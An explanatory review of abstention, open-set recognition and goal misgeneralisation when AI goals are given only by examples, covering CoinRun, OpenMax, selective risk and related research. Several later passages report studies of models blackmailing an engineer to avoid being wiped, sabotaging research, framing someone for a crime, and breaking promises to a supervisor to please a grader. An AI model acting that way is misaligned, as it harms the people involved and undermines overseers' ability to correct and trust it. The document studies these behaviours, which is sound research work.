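# Abstention and open-set recognition when an AI's goal is given only by examples

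## What examples tell a system, and what they leave open

People often give an AI system a goal through examples instead of a written rule. The examples may be labelled photographs, pictures of a finished job, a recording of someone at work, or answers to imitate. Training produces a rule that fits these examples, and the system applies that rule to new inputs. This usually works when a new input closely resembles the examples, but the examples alone do not settle what the system should do with less similar inputs. The system can apply its rule anyway and risk a mistake, or it can abstain, which means declining to answer or act on an input, whether by rejecting it, stopping, or handing it to someone else.

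Standard machine learning leaves little room for abstention. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual starting point as the closed-set assumption, which is that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A classifier built on this assumption puts every input into one of the classes it knows. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Unless its designers gave it a way to refuse, it will label the face as some kind of food. The same paper gives a higher-stakes example of a self-driving car that must warn its driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike any in its training. Open-set recognition means sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting those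 that belong to none of them.

### Forms of a goal by example

Labelled examples are the oldest way of giving a system its goal by example. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that a car detector detects cars because of its training data, since the formula that scores its errors might be the same for an aeroplane detector. They extend the idea to agents that act. To teach an agent to open a door, the user supplies observations of the world with the door open, and the agent learns to reach similar states. The user need not know how to do the task, and can even find the success examples on the internet.

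Success states leave a gap that is easy to miss. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a state counts as success is

p(success | state) = p(state | success) × p(success) / p(state)

and the examples supply only p(state | success). How often the user visited each state at all, p(state), is missing. Suppose a person tidies things onto a shelf at eye level out of habit, while the robot mostly handles the shelf near the floor. The robot could conclude that high shelves are the better place, when they were merely the convenient one. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore hold that any method of this kind must add an assumption about the user. They work out two: that the user visited states as often as they occur in the agent's own data, or that the agent should prepare for the worst case over all possible users.

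A demonstration shows how a task is done as well as its result. With OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, a user performs a workflow once on a Mac, and the company's agent Codex drafts a reusable skill from the recording. One performance does not reveal which details mattered, so OpenAI advises users to say beforehand which inputs may vary and to add hidden preferences, such as naming conventions, afterwards. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a similar feature and advises users to talk while recording, because the screen does not show why they skip a step or how they choose between two options.

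Language models also learn from example answers, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of answers). *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) used prompts in which a text's sentiment and topic predicted the label equally well, then tested models on texts where the two predicted different labels, such as a positive restaurant review. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested how much the choice of examples matters by comparing an ambiguous pool, whose examples several rules could explain, with an identifying pool, whose examples pointed more firmly to one rule. The prompt template, the queries and the number of examples (two, four or eight) were the same for both pools. Accuracy was consistently higher with the identifying pool, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew, which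 suggests that adding examples is a poor substitute for choosing ones that distinguish between the candidate rules.

Fine-tuning has the same problem on a larger scale. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Chunky Post-Training* that fine-tuning data show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show exactly when it should and shouldn't.

### The number puzzle

*Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates the difficulty with a small puzzle. Someone has in mind a class of numbers that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 and 28. The puzzle is to decide whether 7, 9, 21 and 2 belong to it.

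Arbital lists four rules that fit. A fifth, "all primes", fits just as well.

| Rule | 7 | 9 | 21 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | yes | no | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no | no |
| All primes | yes | no | no | yes |

The rules disagree on each of the four numbers. The list of rules is arbitrary and could go on forever, so a vote among the rows wouldn't settle the matter, even though 7 would win easily. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) uses the single example 16, which fits square numbers, powers of two, numbers ending in 6, and also the class that contains just 97 and 16. All five rules reject 6, and a cautious system might answer only for inputs like this, where every rule agrees.

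Most people feel that some of these rules are silly, and they are probably right, but that feeling comes from them and not from the seven answers. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared human judgements on 255 sets of example numbers with those of OpenAI's o1-mini. Given one number, people extended the class both to its neighbours and to numbers that shared a rule with it, such as multiples of 5, while the model kept to the number it had seen. Given three numbers, both relied on rules. o1-mini is an old model, and newer ones may well behave differently. But people and o1-mini drew different classes from the same examples, so the difference came from the learners.

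### Ways an input can be unfamiliar

A distribution shift is any difference between the training inputs and the inputs a system receives in use. An input from a different source than the training examples is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. These terms cover several situations that should be handled differently.

A known class can appear in a form that the training examples didn't include. A pencil sketch of a pizza still shows a pizza, even if every training picture was a photograph. This is an example of covariate shift, in which inputs change in appearance or frequency but the right answer for each input stays the same. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) express this as a change in P(X) between training and use while P(Y | X) stays the same, where X is the input and Y is its class.

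Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to a class that the examples never contained, such as a selfie among photos of dishes, so no known label is right. Wang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays fixed, the reverse of covariate shift. This definition separates the two shifts in theory, but Yang and colleagues note that a change in the classes naturally changes the inputs too. Real test sets often mix both shifts. The distinction still matters because a good system should keep answering under covariate shift but make no prediction under semantic shift.

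Finally, an input can look familiar even though it separates features that always occurred together in the examples. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retell a parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It learned to sort the pictures by brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud. They add a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, in whose laboratory a classifier recognised types of bug by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which varied with the day the slides were made. A Soviet tank on a cloudy day belongs to a known class and appears in familiar weather, but the combination is new. *OoD-Bench* (2021) makes a corresponding formal distinction between diversity shift, where features take values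 absent from training, and correlation shift, where the values are the same but their probabilities change.

In the number puzzle, for example, all the odd numbers among the seven answers are prime, and none of the even numbers are. But 9, which lies between 5 and 13, is odd and not prime, while 2 is an even prime.

Broken pairings are the hardest kind of unfamiliarity to notice. Each feature is within its usual range, so checking the features one by one reveals nothing unusual. If a network can sort its training pictures by brightness, training doesn't require it to represent the shape of a tank, and it may represent the cloudy Soviet tank almost identically to an American one. Testing on more pictures from the same source doesn't help. This problem is called underspecification, which *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) explains as a training process that can yield many distinct predictors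 that behave alike in validation but differently in deployment. When an agent stays competent on such inputs but pursues the wrong one of two goals that matched in training, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation.

Experiments on images partly support this. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tested detection on inputs with a familiar background but none of the known classes. Detection got severely worse as the correlation between background and label in the training set increased. Methods that use the network's internal features helped much less with these inputs than with unfamiliar inputs that lacked the background. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still treats shared context as an obstacle. The test inputs combine a new class with a familiar setting, so they are only indirect evidence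 about the cloudy Soviet tank, where the class is known.

Language models provide more direct examples. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5+8=13, could reply that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The larger Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a son locked in a room as an amusing riddle. Murray and colleagues attribute such failures to cues, such as the form of a question, that had accompanied a behaviour in the training data. They built an automated search for these failures, and 52% of the prompts it returned for Haiku 4.5 led the model to contradict the user without justification, compared with 9% for Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these figures are little evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet one. The failures did persist when the prompts were reworded. The researchers rephrased each prompt 20 times and sampled 100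 replies to each version, and average failure rates in most of the experiments were still in the tens of percent.

### Possible responses and what they cost

When its examples do not settle how to treat an input, a system can apply the simplest rule that fits them. In the puzzle, that rule is "all odd numbers", which also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999. If the simplest rule is wrong, the system does something nobody wanted with full confidence. Taylor and colleagues imagine a machine that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then makes extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper.

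The narrowest rule avoids that but excludes too much. A system that accepts as screwdrivers only the 10,000 it has seen cannot make a new one, because it cannot copy any of them as precisely as it scanned them. Arbital calls for a rule in between, simple enough to allow a sixth burrito after five examples but narrow enough to exclude a poisoned one. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a reasonable rule of this kind would be. A narrow rule also differs from abstention, because a rule such as "only these four" definitely rejects 7, possibly wrongly.

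A system that abstains makes no claim about 7 either way. Someone else then has to do the work, including on inputs that the system would have got right. With a photo sorter this is a nuisance, but in a moving car the person may not be ready to take over.

Asking a good question can recover the missing information, though it takes a person's time. A tank classifier that has settled on brightness might ask about pictures of middling brightness, but the replies would only refine the wrong rule. Asking about an American tank in sunshine would be more useful because it would test whether brightness is the right rule at all. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) found that language models can often resolve an ambiguous task by asking the user informative questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test for language models, counts a request for clarification as abstention. This is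 reasonable in that the model withholds a direct answer either way, but the burdens differ enough that it is better to treat asking as one option a system has after abstaining.

### Coverage, selective risk and AUROC

Researchers comparing systems that may abstain need to count both mistakes and abstentions. Consider a hypothetical food classifier trained to recognize pizza, sushi and salad, using pizza photographs that all included a delivery box. It gives each input a strangeness score from 0 to 1.

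| Input | Strangeness | Label it would give | Right? | Known class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza in a box | 0.05 | pizza | yes | yes |
| Sushi on a plate | 0.10 | sushi | yes | yes |
| Salad in a pizza box | 0.15 | pizza | no | yes |
| Salad in a bowl | 0.20 | salad | yes | yes |
| Sushi in dim light | 0.30 | sushi | yes | yes |
| Apple pie in a pizza box | 0.35 | pizza | no | no |
| Salad from above | 0.45 | salad | yes | yes |
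| Selfie | 0.60 | sushi | no | no |
| Pencil sketch of a pizza | 0.70 | pizza | yes | yes |
| Bicycle | 0.90 | salad | no | no |

The designers choose a threshold τ, and the system answers an input x only if its confidence score g(x) is at least τ. Otherwise it abstains (*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, 2025). Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) interprets selective risk as the risk of a silent failure, which is a wrong prediction that the system did not withhold.

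With no threshold, the system answers all ten inputs and gets four wrong, so coverage is 100% and selective risk is 40%. With a threshold of 0.4, it answers six and gets two wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 33%. At 0.12, it answers two, both correctly, so coverage is 20% and selective risk is zero. Neither number means much alone, since a system can reach a low risk by answering almost nothing. Medical work uses the same two measures. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) keeps the most confident share of predictions, defers the rest, and traces how the error rate changes as that share grows from a single case to all of them.

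AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If "unfamiliar" means belonging to a new class, the table has three unfamiliar inputs and seven familiar ones, which makes 21 pairs. The apple pie ranks as stranger than five of the familiar inputs, the selfie six and the bicycle all seven, so 18 of the 21 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.86.

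The sketch accounts for two of the three lost pairs. The system would have labelled it correctly, but any threshold that makes the system abstain on the selfie also makes it abstain on the sketch. The salad in the pizza box does not lower the AUROC, because its class is known and its score is low. However, the system labels it wrongly, and would have to abstain on eight of the ten inputs to withhold that answer.

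## How a learner extends a goal beyond its examples

Other trained networks, like a classifier with no way to refuse, produce an output for any input in the right format. A game-playing agent, for example, turns any screen of pixels into a probability for each button. So by default, a system extends its goal to unfamiliar inputs whenever it runs on them, using whatever rule it happened to learn in training.

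When several rules fit, as in the number puzzle, the learner's own tendencies, called its inductive bias, decide between them. The network's design, the training procedure and any data the network learned from earlier all contribute to this bias. A network may learn a proxy, meaning a stand-in that coincides with the intended goal during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect this when the proxy uses simpler features or is achieved more often along the way. They compare this with evolution, which selected for the number of descendants and produced people who care more about food and love.

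A rule that is simple for a person may not be simple for a network. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) used geometric pictures that anyone could sort perfectly with one very simple rule. Models trained on labels alone failed to learn that rule despite having more than enough data, and often learned wrong rules that generalised badly.

### The CoinRun experiment

The classic demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. Training took 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated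 levels, and the agents saw only the pixels on the screen.

The reward was correct throughout because it always came from the coin. But the agents received it only on the training levels, so those levels were their examples of the goal. On every one of them, "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skill carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. It happened consistently when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. In a capability failure, the agent would instead die or get stuck. Langosco and colleagues consider the wrong goal more dangerous, since a capable agent can use its skill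 to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one only has accidents.

The coin did have some influence. The trained agent missed it less often than the researchers calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible. They also made the end wall permeable to check whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going.

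Training had also produced a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall. So the part that chose the moves had learned "go right", the critic had learned something like "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin".

Langosco and colleagues did not measure the agent's confidence directly, but the critic's estimates are suggestive. On 950 images from different stages of the game, the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Ideally, the system would detect that something is off when there is no coin at the end of a level, but the critic's estimates gave no sign of this.

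Agents learned unintended goals in other games too. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had given it no reason to prefer shape over colour, so only someone who knew that the designers wanted lines could call this a mistake. In another maze, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

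It takes some care to say that an agent is pursuing a wrong goal and not just malfunctioning. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One treats it as the work of an agent with some reward function R, and the other as the work of a device d that maps observations to actions with no goal:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight that each reward function or device has before the path is observed. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the test is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so the diagnosis in CoinRun relies on observing the agent's behaviour.

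### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem in general terms in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let U be the training objective, Ũ another goal, and S the set of conditions under which training takes place. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if the two goals have exactly the same optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) under every condition in S. CoinRun comes close to this because the coin is always at the far right in training, so the best way to get the coin is also the best way to get to the far right.

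Their lemma states that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues Ũ outside S. It rests on three assumptions:

- The environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ.
- Ũ diverges substantially from U, which means that under some new condition every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U.
- The training method may output any agent that acts optimally for U under all the conditions in S.

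The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for Ũ everywhere. Under the training conditions, ambiguity makes its behaviour optimal for U as well, so its record is perfect and training may produce it. Under the new condition it still acts optimally for Ũ, and therefore performs very badly as measured by U.

How much this proves depends on the third assumption. Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others, which is why the CoinRun agents kept moving to the right. But Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it could produce either one, and in that sense indifference must be common. The lemma also gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how often training produces the wrong goal. It is mainly useful for showing where to intervene. Developers can remove the ambiguity by training on situations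 where the goals call for different behaviour, or they can find something that reliably makes training favour the intended goal.

In CoinRun, removing the ambiguity by placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why 2% may not be enough in other settings. Practical training only gets within some ε of the best possible average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the proxy and the intended goal conflict in a share α of the levels. An agent that follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can still produce this agent.

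In one set of experiments, a mouse searched mazes for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the levels. The share of levels that had to break the usual pattern was about the same in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% in a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish.

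Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. Regret is high on levels where the agent ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels. The version that performed best in their experiments avoided the wrong goal in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. However, it calculated the best possible score by solving each level exactly. When the same adversary estimated that score from past attempts, the method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

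The method also requires a correct reward in the rare levels and a source of such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that when no available level separates the goals, other approaches may be necessary, such as letting the agent ask an expert.

Some goals are hard to separate because the people or programs that define success also judge it. Friedl and colleagues imagine a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct, using correct labels from a human engineer. The system may learn either "say whether the code is correct" or "say what the engineer would say". These goals differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to see, so the engineer can't correctly label the examples that would separate them. They prove that training which is indifferent in the sense above may therefore produce a system that simulates its evaluator, even when the evaluator makes no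 mistakes during training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measured a fairly similar case in OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. Pleasing the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) and doing what the developers intend earn the same reward whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of the model at each stage and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

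Early in the run, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. But the model did become more responsive to the grader as training went on, even though the reward had not distinguished the two goals where they agreed. Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider range of training tasks would fix this, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will score well on the new tasks too.

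### Training on reasons as well as behaviour

If more examples can't separate two goals, developers can try to steer the learner towards the right one by adding explanations. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) gave agents tasks in which several features each predicted the reward perfectly during training but no longer occurred together in the test. Learning to predict a written explanation along with the task helped the agents tell the features apart and could shape how they generalised.

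An instruction attached to the training examples can change what a language model learns from them. Suppose a set of training answers is useful but rude. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "be rude", can make the model show less of it once the instruction is removed. The proposed explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the rudeness, so training puts less pressure on the model to become rude in general. The instruction's meaning has to match the trait, and the model may still show some of the trait without the instruction. The experiments covered only training on example answers and did not test reinforcement learning.

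*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared correct behaviour alone with correct behaviour accompanied by reasons. It used three tests in which Anthropic's Claude models could reach a goal by, respectively, blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model handles a company's email, learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe the model, and finds evidence that he is having an affair.

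Earlier Claude models sometimes chose blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in the training examples. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that an agent uses. They think that in a situation this training did not cover, the model relied on its much larger body of earlier training text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is some evidence for this explanation.

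The researchers first tried to fix the problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always declined the harmful option. This lowered the average rate of harmful behaviour across the three tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about rules and honesty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still declined in these responses, but it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%.

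| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size (tokens) | Average harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas, correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, correct behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

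(A token is a word or part of a word.) The last two rows come from a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. This dataset is much less like the tests than one in which the assistant faces the dilemma itself, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data of that kind. Almost all of the benefit depended on a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave.

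These figures support the idea that reasons help, but they don't isolate the effect of reasons. The best set of instructions also told the assistant to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so the responses probably differed in attitude as well as in explanation. The final rewrite also changed more than the reasons.

The held-out tests better show how far the lesson extends. Training on dilemmas close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on Anthropic's broader automated assessment, whereas the model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of it. The same pattern appears in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the artificial dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from those dilemmas it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them.

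Descriptions can help even without demonstrations. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on generated documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material targeted the tests, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

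All these tests count harmful actions, so a model can pass them by confidently doing the right thing, whether or not it recognised the situation as unfamiliar. In selective prediction terms, the training lowered the error rate at full coverage. That is valuable, but a system with a better rule still needs some way to tell when the rule no longer applies.

### Demonstrations with instructions

Robots face a similar problem when people teach them by demonstration. Suppose someone guides a robot arm along a curved path to deliver a mug of coffee, passing a laptop and a person. The robot could conclude that it should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or simply move in curves. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, add a spoken or written instruction, such as "Stay away from my laptop". (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward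 function from demonstrations.)

Their robot describes each moment with 19 numbers, which give the positions of the arm, the table, the laptop and the person, and the angle of the robot's hand. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). Training then adds a penalty for each state s:

Σ_j (1 − m_j) × | r(s with number j changed at random) − r(s) |

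where r is the learned reward. If the person's position is irrelevant, for example, then changing it should leave the reward the same, and the penalty grows if it doesn't. This pushes the robot away from rules that fit the demonstrations by coincidence. An earlier method that simply fed the instruction into the reward model needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

The penalty is also fairly robust to the language model's mistakes. When Hwang and colleagues instead deleted the numbers the model judged irrelevant, its mistakes badly hurt performance, because a wrongly deleted number could not be recovered.

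Real instructions, however, are often vague. They may leave out the object ("Stay away") or what to do about it ("Table"). For such cases, a language model guesses what the person meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends away from the laptop, the instruction probably concerned the laptop. When trained with these clarified instructions, the new method picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than the earlier method did with the vague ones. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit of the clarification step, because the researchers ran that step five times and used the most accurate run.

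Averaged over the five runs, the language model's suggestions included the correct meaning 76.4% of the time. The model could return several meanings when more than one was plausible, but it returned only 1.12 on average. A robot that hears "Stay away" and guesses the wrong object learns the wrong preference without asking for clarification. The evaluation also gave no credit for abstaining, because the learned reward always had to prefer one of the two paths. Hwang and colleagues suggest explicit uncertainty estimates and feedback from people as future improvements.

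## Open-set recognition: drawing a boundary around the known classes

The last step of an ordinary classifier is what forces it to choose one of its known classes. A neural network computes a score v_j for each known class j, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

P(class j) = e^(v_j) / Σ_i e^(v_i)

The classifier assigns probabilities only to the known classes, and these add up to 1 whatever the input is. A classifier that knows pizza, sushi and salad must therefore divide all the probability for a selfie among those three. If it divided the probability evenly, a threshold on the highest probability would catch the selfie. But *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) reports that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities for every class.

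A classifier describes each input by a list of numbers, called features, which place it as a point in a space. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) explains that ordinary training divides this entire space among the known classes, including the parts with no examples. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary as far as possible from both. An SVM trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds will label a raccoon "dog" if it lands on the dogs' side of the boundary, however far it is from any dog in the training set.

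Adding an "other" class helps with the kinds of non-dog that its examples include, but nobody can collect examples of everything. Older classifiers with a reject option don't solve the problem either, because they still assume that every input belongs to a known class (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018, *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*). These classifiers abstain when an input could be either of two known classes, but the raccoon may be far from the boundary between them.

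### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space. Let f(x) be 1 if a rule accepts the input x as a member of the class and 0 if it doesn't. Let O be the open space, and S a large ball that contains both O and the examples of the class. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Open space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies far from any example. If a rule accepts an area of 50 square units and 40 of them are open space, its open space risk is 0.8. The formula ignores how often unknown inputs occur in each place, so despite its name, open space risk is not the probability of a mistake. Scheirer and colleagues justify the formula by a principle of indifference, which treats all labels as equally likely where there is no evidence for any of them.

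An SVM does very badly by this measure. Suppose all the training examples lie within a distance r of a central point, the boundary passes through that point, and everything between r and a larger distance R counts as open space. With d features, the open space risk is 1 − (r/R)^d. If R is ten times r, the risk is 0.99 with two features and practically 1 with the 3,780 features that Scheirer and colleagues used in some experiments.

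They define open-set recognition as choosing the rule f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_ε(f)

where R_ε is the error on the training examples and λ sets how much that error counts. The objective penalises a rule for claiming too much space, but nothing in it penalises a rule for claiming too little. Accepting only a tiny neighbourhood around each example would give no training error and no open space risk. This is the equivalent of "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" in the number puzzle. A practical method therefore has to restrict which rules it considers, or add a penalty for narrowness.

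### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a task is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (classes to recognise + test classes))

Suppose a system trains on six classes, has to recognise the same six, and is tested on ten. The fraction is 12/16, or 0.75, and its square root is about 0.87, so the openness is about 0.13. If the test contained only the six known classes, the openness would be zero.

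The formula can give a negative openness when a system has to recognise only some of its training classes. Geng and colleagues give the example of 3 classes to recognise, 10 training classes and 15 test classes. They replace the number of classes to recognise with the number of training classes, which gives an openness of 0.11 in this example and leaves the result of the earlier example unchanged.

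Both versions only count classes, and the count matters little. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested classifiers that knew 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 unknown classes raised the openness from 0.18 to 0.59 but lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006. Keeping the number at 1,000 and choosing unknown classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06.

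### The 1-vs-Set machine

The first method that Scheirer and colleagues built on their definition keeps the SVM's flat boundary and adds another one behind the class. It handles one class at a time:

1. Train a linear SVM, which gives every training example a score according to its position relative to the boundary.
2. Place a second plane, parallel to the boundary, at the highest-scoring example of the class. The space between the planes is a slab.
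3. Move each plane from one example's score to the next, in whichever direction lowers the sum of the slab's risk and the training error.
4. Shift both planes slightly more, by amounts that the user can set, and accept a new input only if its score falls between them.

Let w be the width of the slab divided by the width needed to hold all the examples of the class. The main part of the slab's risk is w + 1/w, which equals 2 when the slab just fits the examples and rises to 2.5 when the slab is twice or half as wide. The 1/w term penalizes narrowness, which the general objective does not do. Two optional terms let the user give extra weight to the space next to each plane.

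In one experiment, each classifier trained on 70 images of one class and 14 images from each of five other classes. It then had to pick out 30 new images of its class from among 435 images of other classes, most of which it had never seen. Scheirer and colleagues scored the results by F-measure, which combines the share of accepted images that belong to the class with the share of the class's images that the classifier accepts. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a classifier that rejects almost everything gets most of the images right. The 1-vs-Set machine was significantly better than ordinary linear SVMs in all but one comparison. All the methods got worse as openness increased.

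A slab is bounded in only one direction, though. It extends forever along the two planes, so an input can be very far from every dog and still fall between the planes.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult adapted the idea to deep networks by replacing softmax with OpenMax, a function that uses the pattern of scores across all the classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark typically gets a high score for "hammerhead", fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales, and a low one for "baseball". An image from an unknown class may get a high score for "hammerhead" without the rest of this pattern.

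After ordinary training, the method averages the network's scores for the correctly classified training images in each class to get a typical pattern for that class. It then measures how far each image's scores are from its class's pattern and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted curve describes how unusual a genuine member of the class can be.

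For a new image, the method computes the distance to the typical patterns of the ten highest-scoring classes. The curve gives each of these classes a weight ω between 0 and 1, which is lower the more extreme the distance is. The class keeps a fraction ω of its score, and the rest goes to an additional class numbered 0, "unknown":

new v_j = ω_j v_j

v_0 = Σ_j (1 − ω_j) v_j

Softmax then runs on all the scores, including v_0, the score for "unknown". Suppose three classes have scores of 10, 4 and 2. Ordinary softmax gives the top class a probability of 99.7%. If that class has a weight of 0.3 and the other two keep their full scores, its score drops to 3, the other 7 points go to "unknown", and the probability of "unknown" is 93%. The system abstains if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the most probable class has a probability below a threshold.

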